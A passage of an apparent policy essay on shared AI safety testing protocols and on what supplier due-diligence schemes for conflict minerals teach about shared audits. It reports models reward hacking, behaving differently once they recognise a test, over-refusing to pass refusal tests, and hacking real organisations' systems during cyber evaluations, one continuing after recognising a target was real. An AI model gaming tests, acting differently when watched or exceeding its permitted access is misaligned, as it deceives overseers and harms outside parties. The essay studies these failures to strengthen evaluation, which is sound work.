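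The third exercise, in mid-2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyber attacks. The organisers were more interested in problems with the test methods than in the models' scores. The three exercises are good evidence that government institutes can run a test together, but they provide little evidence about which models are safe, and none produced a score that a regulator could have used to stop a release.

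In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so the other could examine how the models themselves behaved. The tests focused much more on the models' tendencies, such as flattery, deception and willingness to help with misuse, than on dangerous capabilities.

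Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Claude, while o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models in many of the tests. OpenAI found that Claude followed the right instructions well when instructions conflicted, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes.

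That last result depends heavily on scoring. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 20 right, while another answers 90 and gets 45 right. If the score is the number of correct answers, the second model wins by 45 to 20. If the score is the share of given answers that are correct, the first wins by 67% to 50%. If a wrong answer cancels a right one, the first wins by 10 to 0. All three rules are defensible, and a company that chose the rule after seeing the results could nearly always choose one that favored its model.

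Other problems also made the results hard to compare. Each company had developed its tests while working on its own models, and knew much more about getting good results from those models than from its rival's. The companies also did not share one set of tests, so nobody could combine the two reports into a single ranking. The exercise did show that competitors could give each other access and publish unflattering results about themselves, which had been far from certain.

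### What a common protocol gains

A common protocol makes comparison possible and should also make testing cheaper. If a good set of practice networks costs $2 million to build and $100,000 to run for each assessment, four assessors who each build their own set and test one model would spend $8.4 million in total. Sharing one set would reduce that to $2.4 million. The saving would be greatest for new assessors and smaller developers, who could not afford to build such a test alone.

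NIST started a limited version of this in July 2026. Under its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data, with common metrics and scoring. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes going further by having third parties run all the benchmarks whose scores developers report when they release a model. Developers could also give the third parties their private tests, which would be kept secret while being run on rivals' models.

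A common protocol also makes replication easier. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a test often reveals coding errors, biased scoring or surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. But an assessor may need a nearly identical model and full documentation, down to the exact prompts, and developers may be unwilling to reveal the techniques involved. A common protocol can supply the documentation and require enough attempts to show how much a model's results vary between runs, though it can't remove that variation. Budgets are limited, so it makes sense to concentrate replication on surprising or safety-critical results and those near a threshold, as the Forum suggests.

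Evaluations need assessors who use different methods, even when results can be replicated. If the common task set omits an important kind of attack, ten assessors who follow it will all miss that attack, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. It would be better to spend part of the testing budget on the common protocol and the rest on tests that assessors design themselves.

A common protocol may help most by giving developers less room to choose favourable settings. Suppose Larch's model has a true success rate of 30%, and the company tries five equally reasonable harnesses, makes ten attempts with each, and publishes only the lowest score. The chance of at most one success with any given harness is about 15%, so the chance that Larch can publish a score of 10% or less without falsifying anything is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%.

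Fixing the harness in advance would prevent this, but a harness sometimes fails halfway through a test, and testers need to be able to repair it. *PREP-Eval v1.0* allows for repairs by having evaluators register their plan before the test, then document and justify any departures. Larch could still change its harness, but it would have to explain the change and couldn't quietly drop the other four results. Someone outside the company would need to hold the plan and compare it with the final report, because otherwise Larch could register five plans and publish whichever matched its best score.

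## How common tests can mislead

Even if Larch registers a single plan, follows it exactly and publishes every result, the score can be a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. A common test spreads that error to every developer that takes it. Developers may train their models towards the test, or its questions may leak into training data. A model may behave differently once it recognises that it is being tested. If the test leaves out something important, everyone who relies on it will miss the same thing.

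### Optimising for the score

When a company needs a certain score to release a model, it will work on raising that score. It can do this without cheating. For example, its engineers might notice that the model fails a shared refusal test mostly on questions about poisons, and train it on a few thousand similar questions. The score goes up, but the model is safer only if the training carries over to requests that aren't in the test. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

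Refusal tests are especially easy to optimise for, because a model can pass by refusing more. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. One of its examples, which Kumari relays, is a model that refuses every question about suicide or self-harm. The model would score well but leave a person in crisis without help.

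Artificial Analysis' Safety Index, a common score launched on 1 December, partly deals with this. According to *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the index measures whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would do badly. It combines four public evaluations with one that Artificial Analysis developed, which checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The public evaluations make the index easier to check, but also easier to train for.

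A developer can also raise its score by entering many variants of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. As with Larch's five harnesses, publishing only the best result would make a model look better than it is.

Models can learn to game a test without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful outputs, a trick that fools the scorer earns the same reward as real success. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it was the reason METR could not settle on one time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass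 evaluation systems less often*. The exact rates are uncertain with so few scenarios, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. If both models scored 70% on a test with a weak scorer, more of Gemini 3.8 Flash's score would probably come from reward hacking.

### Two audits of coding tests

Some of the best evidence that common tests can be faulty comes from software engineering. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of each problem and writes a fix, which is then checked with hidden tests. Developers reported their scores with major releases, and OpenAI used the benchmark to help track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, so errors in the benchmark could affect safety decisions as well as marketing.

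OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The remaining seven had other faults.

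The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a model had trouble with. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If a model could not fairly solve any of them, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best published score of 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) were broken. Software engineers separately reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that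 the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

A commenter on the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* separately audited the full set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, a lower figure than OpenAI's. Part of the gap exists because OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if their tests were too lenient, which makes a task too easy rather than unsolvable. Without the tasks that reviewers put mainly in this category, OpenAI's counts fall to about 23% and 25%.

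The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but by the agents' count only 72.6% of the tasks were sound. A model that solved all of those, and every task with lenient tests, would still need to pass about 26 more tasks to reach 80.3%, or about 36 by the engineers' count. On these remaining tasks, the tests can be expected to reject many correct solutions, or the instructions leave out or misstate what the tests require. A model might pass some of them by guessing well, or it might have found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

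OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to remove faulty problems from an older benchmark, with three experts reviewing each problem. It later recommended a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew that recommendation after about 30% of the replacement's tasks turned out to be faulty. A safety regulator who had written either benchmark into a rule would have had trouble keeping the rule up to date.

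### Questions that leak into training

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Models learn from enormous collections of public text and code, and SWE-bench Verified draws on public projects that many people discuss online.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. These tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best published score had gained in the previous six months. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it.

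OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 could see the problem, the answer and the hidden tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it had memorized. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed too much. All three models reproduced parts of the problem text or the original human fix for some tasks. Gemini recited details of both when given only a task's identification number. This shows that contamination affected models from all three developers, but not how much it raised each score, which anyone comparing the models would want to know.

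The same method turned up fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could produce a complete original fix.

Contamination can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on the test. If Larch's model has seen the solutions to a set of practice networks, its hacking score will be too high, and Larch may add safeguards it doesn't need. If the model has seen the questions in a refusal test, it may refuse those questions but answer similar ones from real users, so it will look safer than it is. Faults in the tests can also make capability scores too low. For example, an overly strict scorer makes a model look less capable than it is, which is falsely reassuring if the capability is dangerous.

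### Tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by showing models a mix of tests and real interactions. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit.

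The 83% measures how well a model can tell whether it is being tested when asked, while the 13% counts only suspicions a model voiced unprompted. A model could recognise far more tests than it mentions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Researchers have less evidence of whether a user's apparent identity influences newer models. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads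 Transluce, said this was no longer visible in newer ones.

Models may behave better in tests than in real use. Suppose Larch's model breaks a safety rule in 5% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and never breaks the rule in a test it recognises. Its measured rate would be 1% (0.2 × 5%), so it would pass a test that allowed 2%.

But models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about what an evaluator wants, were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that this may be partly due to what a model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model might try to get past a warning if it sees the warning as another obstacle in a puzzle. If Larch's model broke the rule in 15% of the tests it recognised, its measured rate would be 13% (0.8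 × 15% + 0.2 × 5%), more than twice the real figure.

An assessor therefore can't infer from a passing result how often a model will misbehave in use without knowing how often it recognised the test and how that affected its behaviour. Comparisons between models may be more reliable. OpenAI found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production. This can help somewhat when a customer is choosing between two models, but a regulator with a fixed pass mark needs to know the actual rate of misbehaviour.

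Realistic tests help only for a time. OpenAI notes that environments that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because more capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies in made-up data. A common test probably becomes less useful sooner than a private one, because its format and examples are more likely to appear in training data.

### One contractor and four developers

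Irregular, a security company, runs hacking exercises on frontier models before their release. In 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems during its tests.

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found six in which Claude had got into outside systems, all involving Irregular's test environment. The instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open.

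In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its practice target, a fictional company, and instead attacked a real organisation that happened to own a domain with that name. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data, and it continued even after its written reasoning identified the system as real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines. It had considered that this might be the real internet but concluded otherwise, partly because the machines' calendars showed 2026. In the last run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

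In this case, Claude correctly recognized that it was in a test but misjudged where the test ended, which is an unusual way for evaluation awareness to go wrong.

The developers' and testers' own statements distinguish Irregular's cases from two others that summer:

| Incident | Did Irregular run the test? | How the model reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Yes | Connection left open by mistake |
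| OpenAI: exercise that Irregular reported on 29 July | Yes | Connection left open by mistake |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Yes | Connection left open by mistake |
| Google: Gemini, in May | Yes | Improper access during the test |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | No | Models escaped through an unknown security flaw |
| UK AI Security Institute: GPT-5.6 Sol and another lab's models | No | Institute allowed access on purpose |

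OpenAI (2026) confirms the Irregular and British incidents and says both are separate from the Hugging Face incident. The account of Meta's part relies on a spokesperson's statement, which Willison (2026) quotes. Google confirmed its incident only in September, after a Wall Street Journal report. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini guessed a password at a company with the same name as a fictional target, and used credentials it had found online to enter other systems. Google said it had not needed to announce this because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

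Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three different scenarios. The matching company name may well explain several of the break-ins, including some at other developers, but it doesn't explain the software package, so the open connection is the more likely common cause.

The companies also assign blame differently. Meta's spokesperson called the problem "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular accepts that it unintentionally made internet access available and failed to notice the matching name. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that either could have prevented the incidents by checking the connection beforehand or monitoring the logs. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also questions Meta's containment and monitoring.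 The fairest reading is that Irregular was responsible for the configuration, and that both Irregular and its customers should have checked it. METR's review could still change this assessment, at least for Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents in early October.

Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but nobody identified the problem until late July. Irregular explains that customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that it is hard to pick out a real attack from thousands of simulated ones using monitoring tools. These explanations are plausible, but four developers had hired the same outside specialist, so a single mistake could affect them all, even though the arrangement looks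 like four separate safeguards.

### Misses that assessors share

A regulator might respond by requiring more assessors. Suppose each of three assessors has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw in Larch's model. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

Now suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a blind spot that all three share, perhaps because they use the same task set. There is then a 20% chance that the flaw falls in the blind spot and everyone misses it. In the other 80% of cases, each assessor misses it independently with probability 12.5%, which keeps each one's total at 30% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). The chance that all three miss it is

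0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%.

Each assessor is as good as before, but together they are more than seven times as likely to miss the flaw. Adding a fourth assessor with the same blind spot would lower the chance that they all miss it only to 20.0%. Replacing one of the original three with someone who works differently, but is also wrong 30% of the time, would lower it to about 6.4%. The two remaining assessors both miss the flaw 21.25% of the time, and the newcomer would catch it in 70% of those cases.

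Nobody knows the real numbers for frontier models, and an assessor can't easily tell how much of its error other assessors share. But the calculation suggests that when three assessors all report that a model is safe, a regulator should ask whether they used the same tasks, software, graders and contractor.

### What a single prompt leaves out

Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. According to Anthropic's November paper, this format can miss failures because people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the paper's warning that a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth.

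In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question sounds harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user is preparing a romance scam. A test that scored each answer separately could give the model full marks.

Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Testing over several turns can change a score a great deal. If a model has a 3% chance of giving a bad answer at each turn, regardless of earlier turns, it would fail 3% of single-prompt tests but about 26% of ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A persistent user makes bad answers more likely in later turns, so the real gap could be larger.

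Simulated conversations cost more and are harder to compare, because the simulated user may press one model harder than another. Tests on this scale usually need an AI grader, and Anthropic notes that such graders can miss harmful information or give higher scores to longer answers and to models from their own developer. A grader might pass an answer because it includes a safety warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. If every assessor used the same grader, they would all make that mistake. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to check AI graders against human experts, which reduces the savings from automated grading.

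The paper comes from Anthropic, which sells models and grades many of its own tests, but the paper's main criticisms apply to Anthropic's tests as much as to anyone else's.

### Keeping a test useful

Secret tasks are the most direct protection against contamination. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it acknowledges that they take a lot of resources. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI and the forum commenter could audit SWE-bench Pro because they could read its tasks. If 30% of the tasks in a secret test were broken, a developer would see only a disappointing score and could not tell why. The body that runs a secret test should therefore pay somebody else to audit it before any developer's release depends on it.

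A simpler precaution for public tests is a canary string, a unique piece of text in the test files that lets developers find and remove them from training data. It works only if developers search for it, and it doesn't help them find copies or discussions of the test that omit it.

Even secret tasks become less secret with use, since testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the tasks there. Regularly replacing some of the tasks, called rotation, limits how many have been exposed. If a set of practice networks costs $2 million to build, replacing a quarter of it every year costs about $500,000. Rotation also makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose last year's model broke into 30% of the old networks and this year's breaks into 40% of the new ones. Running last year's model on the new networks would show how much of the difference comes from easier tasks. If it now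 scores 36%, the new model is only four points better. This comparison requires developers to keep old models available.

Open-ended investigation is harder to optimise for, because the developer doesn't know exactly what the investigator will try. It can also find problems that nobody has thought to write a test for. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with open-ended searches for misbehaviour by AI agents, and it also monitors how models behave in real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that assessors have to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt was less convinced by random samples of real use, because they don't reveal new problems before they happen.

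An open-ended investigation may find nothing only because the investigator ran out of time or ideas. Two investigators will also look in different places, so their reports can't be used for a ranking or a pass mark, while a common minimum test can. It makes sense to require both the test and the investigation, and to treat a pass on the test as permission to start the investigation rather than a reason to skip it.

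Using several assessors helps more when they work more differently from each other. A rule could require at least one assessor to use its own tasks, harness and infrastructure. This would cost more than sharing everything, and the rule might be hard to meet at first, since four leading developers had all used the same company for hacking tests.

Assessors who share infrastructure could at least keep better records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", so that an evaluator who discovers a faulty configuration three months later can tell each customer which runs it affected. Receipts would show which old results to throw out, though they wouldn't prevent another incident like Irregular's. They should cost little compared with the tests.

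Expiry dates would force a test's owners to review it. A one-year limit would have retired SWE-bench Verified in August 2025, six months before OpenAI stopped using it. The same limit might have been too long for SWE-bench Pro, where scores more than tripled in eight months. So a test could also expire early if the best scores approach the maximum, if an audit finds too many faulty tasks, or if models begin to reproduce memorized answers.

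A developer whose model is about to fail a test has an incentive to claim that the test is out of date. If the old test lapses before a replacement is ready, the developer may face no test at all. For refusal tests, a fairly simple solution is to let passes expire but keep counting failures. A leaked test is easier to pass, so if a model still answers the harmful questions, the failure should count, provided the questions are sound.

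## What supplier due-diligence schemes achieved

Manufacturers faced many of these problems long before AI developers did. Makers of phones, cars and clothes have shared supplier audits for about twenty years, often through due-diligence schemes, which are joint programmes for finding abuses such as forced labour or payments to armed groups. Their experience shows how one audit can serve hundreds of companies and what happens when the auditor is wrong.

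### How competitors came to share audits

In the 1990s campaigners exposed child labour and sweatshop conditions in factories that supplied Nike and other famous brands. The brands wrote codes of conduct and sent auditors to check that factories followed them. But a factory often worked for many brands, so it might receive a dozen audits a year, each with a slightly different checklist. Managers complained of "audit fatigue", and the brands paid repeatedly for roughly the same information.

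In the early 2000s, British retailers set up Sedex, a database where a supplier can post one audit for all its customers. In 2004, a group of electronics companies that included Hewlett-Packard, Dell and IBM published a common code for their suppliers. Sharing audits can save a lot of money. If 12 brands each audit the same 500 factories at $3,000 a visit, they spend $18 million in total, while one shared round costs $1.5 million. The brands also gave up little competitive advantage by cooperating, because few people choose a phone based on how well its maker audits suppliers.

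This agreement was easier to reach than the one AI developers are attempting, because the brands were only agreeing on how to audit their suppliers, while SAFA's members would have to agree on audits of themselves.

### One smelter audit for many buyers

The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), which grew out of the electronics group in 2008, applies the idea to metals. It began with tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have long taxed or sold. Tantalum comes from coltan ore and goes into phone and laptop capacitors.

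RMI's audits follow guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes the guidance in its final review of American conflict-minerals rules, GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024). A company should:

1. set up management systems for checking its suppliers
2. identify and assess the risks in its supply chain
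3. respond to those risks
4. carry out an independent audit of the due diligence that smelters and refiners do
5. report on all this every year.

The fourth step concentrates on smelters and refiners because there are so few of them. In 2021 the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) knew of 447 facilities worldwide that processed any of ten minerals, and 309 of them were taking part in, or had already passed, its audit programme or one it recognised. Smelting also mixes ore from different mines, which makes its origin very hard to trace. Gabos (2026), who manages standards at RMI, calls this stage the "pinch point" in *The Responsible Minerals Initiative* and notes that buyers' collective leverage reaches the smelters but weakens further up the chain, among traders and miners.

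An audit starts with a preliminary check, training and a confidentiality agreement. The auditors then walk through the plant, read documents, interview managers and examine a sample of transactions. They verify the country of origin and look more closely at material from conflict-affected or high-risk areas. After reviewers have checked the report, a smelter that meets the standard goes on a public list. A smelter that falls short gets a corrective action plan and free technical help, sometimes with extra time. If it still doesn't meet the standard, it is kept off the list or removed from it.

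RMI has more than 500 member companies, and any of them can check the smelters in its supply chain against the list instead of visiting each one. RMI can't stop anyone from buying a delisted smelter's metal, so the penalty depends on customers refusing to buy it. GAO cites a company that removed every non-conforming smelter and refiner from its supply chain. But GAO also heard that some smelters had left audit programmes altogether, and that manufacturers might be putting less pressure on them to stay.

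These audits check somewhat more than whether a company followed its own rules. Each smelter writes its own method for identifying high-risk areas, and the auditor evaluates whether the method works, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2071* (2025). But the auditor is still judging the smelter's system for tracing where ore comes from, and a smelter with a good system can still receive false documents.

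### What American disclosure law added

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave manufacturers a legal reason to care about these audits. Under rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), companies that use the four metals have had to file annual reports since 2014. Each company asks its suppliers whether the metals may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country. If it has reason to believe they did, it must investigate their source and chain of custody (who held them at each step). The law requires only disclosure, so a company that honestly reported buying from a militia's mine would have complied with it.

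Most companies that investigate where their minerals came from still can't tell. GAO (2016) estimated that 67% of them could not confirm the source in their 2015 filings. The share unable to determine origin was 53% in the 2022 filings, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* review for that year, and 62% in 2023. These sample-based estimates can be off by up to about ten percentage points, so they show no clear improvement over eight years.

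Companies made more progress in determining whether their minerals had financed fighting. About 97% of those that investigated in 2015 couldn't tell, whereas 15% said in 2023 that they could. All of the companies in that 15% reported that their minerals had not benefited armed groups, which is less reassuring than if at least one had found a problem.

Manufacturers depend on what their suppliers tell them. GAO reports that a company may work with about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers, and that 43% of companies named incomplete or inaccurate survey answers as a difficulty. Some suppliers send information about everything they make, including products the customer never bought. Smelters often treat their sources as a trade secret, so an audit programme may tell manufacturers that a smelter buys from "high-risk" countries without naming them.

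The rule also gives companies a reason to claim less, because SEC guidance requires an independent audit of a company's report only if the company labels its products "DRC conflict free". None of the 100 companies in GAO's 2023 sample used that label, and only seven of the 1,017 that filed that year submitted such an audit. Some companies also interpreted 2017 guidance to mean that the SEC would not punish violations. Companies must still file, but Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) notes that enforcement relief for some due-diligence provisions is still in effect.

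Congress had hoped to promote peace by cutting off armed groups' income. GAO compared violence in different parts of eastern Congo between 2004 and 2022 and found no evidence that the rule had reduced it. Violence had spread, particularly around small, informal gold mines. Gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals, so armed groups may have turned to it partly because buyers were watching the others. GAO also compared the neighbouring countries with other low-income countries and found no change in the number of violent events.

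The SEC disputed some of these findings and methods. GAO adjusted its analysis, but the results stayed essentially the same. The effect of one disclosure rule is still hard to isolate in a war with many causes, especially since Congo's government suspended small-scale mining in the eastern provinces for about six months just after Congress passed the act. The level of violence is also a demanding test, because a rule could reduce a militia's income without ending a war. Experts and industry representatives told GAO that the rule had improved tracking and raised awareness of the problem, but the evidence shows less benefit for people living near the mines.

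### What European law added

The EU's conflict minerals regulation, in effect since January 2021, requires importers of the four metals and their ores to carry out due diligence. It also lets the European Commission recognise an industry scheme as equivalent to the law's requirements. RMI applied for this recognition in June 2019. In January 2022 the Commission told RMI that its audit programme did not yet meet all the criteria. RMI applied again that May, and the Commission granted recognition in October 2025.

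The recognition covers only smelters and refiners that import minerals into the EU themselves. Companies that import finished metal keep all their duties, including any duty to arrange an audit. A smelter in the programme is still individually responsible for obeying the regulation. Governments could likewise test an AI assessment scheme before recognising it, and refuse to let membership excuse a violation. But they would have to work faster, because the Commission took more than six years to grant recognition and leading AI models are now replaced after a few months.

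A broader law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, requires large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their supply chains and to act on what they find. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) narrowed it before it applied to anyone. It now covers companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre puts the reduction in scope at 70% and cites a count of 2,907 companies still covered. The maximum fine is now 3% of worldwide turnover, whereas countries previously had to set a maximum of at least 5%, according to ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus*. Most duties apply from July 2029, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

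EAPIL's *EP's First Reading on the Proposal to Amend the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2025) explains that a company can take part in an industry initiative or use third-party verification and still be liable under the directive. But the cuts removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so an injured person now has to find a basis for the claim in national law. Countries also no longer have to let trade unions and campaign groups sue on victims' behalf. Companies may therefore need less protection from lawsuits. Under California's SB 813, by contrast, certification would help a developer defend itself in court.

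### Tags on smuggled ore

Smelters rely on other schemes to trace ore from the mine. The largest has been ITSCI, which the tin industry's trade association set up in 2009 and its tantalum counterpart later joined, according to Global Witness' *The ITSCI Laundromat*. Officials at or near a mine attach a numbered tag to each bag of ore. In Congo, the ore must come from a mine that the government has validated as free of armed groups and child labour.

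The tags' reliability depends on the people who attach them. Global Witness, a campaign group, reported in 2022 that the amount of tin ore tagged at Lubuhu, in eastern Congo, in early 2021 was about 15 times what the two validated mines nearby had produced. One trader said he had declared that ore came from a mine that everyone knew had been idle for a year. ITSCI replied that the report lacked balance and evidence (Mining Weekly, *ITSCI says Global Witness report lacks balance, evidence*).

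A harder test came in April 2024, when M23, a rebel group that Rwanda supports, captured the coltan mines around the Congolese town of Rubaya. These mines produce about 15% of the world's tantalum. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) cites a UN estimate that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes of coltan a month to Rwanda between May and October 2024. Four traders told Global Witness that smuggled coltan received ITSCI tags, which made it look Rwandan. One smuggler said he could call the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed.

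ITSCI questions the UN's estimate because the amount of tantalum ore it tagged rose by only 300 tonnes in 2024. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already high in 2023, and that some coltan may have left Rwanda without tags. ITSCI's figure casts some doubt on how much smuggled ore passed through its system, but it doesn't rebut four separate accounts of how the tags got onto the bags.

All eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan passed Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) audits in 2024 and 2025. Global Witness believes that at least four of them probably processed coltan connected to the war. RMI's *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026) objects that isolated shipping records can't show where material came from or when it was mined. RMI says its own assessments cover hundreds or thousands of transactions, depending on the smelter. Its objection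 is reasonable for particular smelters, since coltan can sit in a warehouse for a year before it reaches them. Several of the smelters also deny the allegations.

However, reviewing more of one smelter's transactions would not fix the main weakness Global Witness identifies, which is that an auditor usually can't see how much ore other smelters buy from the same mine. Suppose a mine can produce 10 tonnes a month, and five smelters each buy 8 tonnes in one month with papers naming that mine. Each auditor sees a purchase within the mine's capacity and finds nothing wrong. But the smelters have bought 40 tonnes in total, so at least 30 must have come from somewhere else. All five auditors could miss this even if they were careful and honest.

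Someone would have to add up the smelters' purchases. Smelters don't want competitors to see what they buy, but they could report their totals in confidence to a neutral body. RMI says it can envision a role for broader trade data and has begun discussing methods. German researchers have also developed a way to identify an ore's origin from its composition, which could help. According to Global Witness, Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply this method and questions its reliability.

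Buyers reacted to the same evidence in different ways. Samsung told Global Witness that it had no concerns about one of the Chinese smelters and cited its RMI audit. Apple had told its suppliers that their smelters must suspend purchases from Congo and Rwanda, because it worried that industry certification could no longer provide the necessary checks. Apple had supported these programmes for years, so its loss of confidence is stronger evidence than a critic's doubts would be.

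Competition between schemes can also weaken the penalty for cheating. ITSCI has suspended or expelled six coltan exporters since 2024, though it later reinstated two, one of them within days. At least two suspended exporters now work with a rival scheme, Better Mining, which doesn't publish its members' names. Better Mining denies having tagged coltan from the conflict and says it has its own checks on new members. Even so, an exporter loses much less by being expelled if another scheme will admit it. AI developers could likewise switch assessors after a bad report if several licensed assessors competed for their business and the next one didn't have to take that report into account.

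### Audits of the wrong thing

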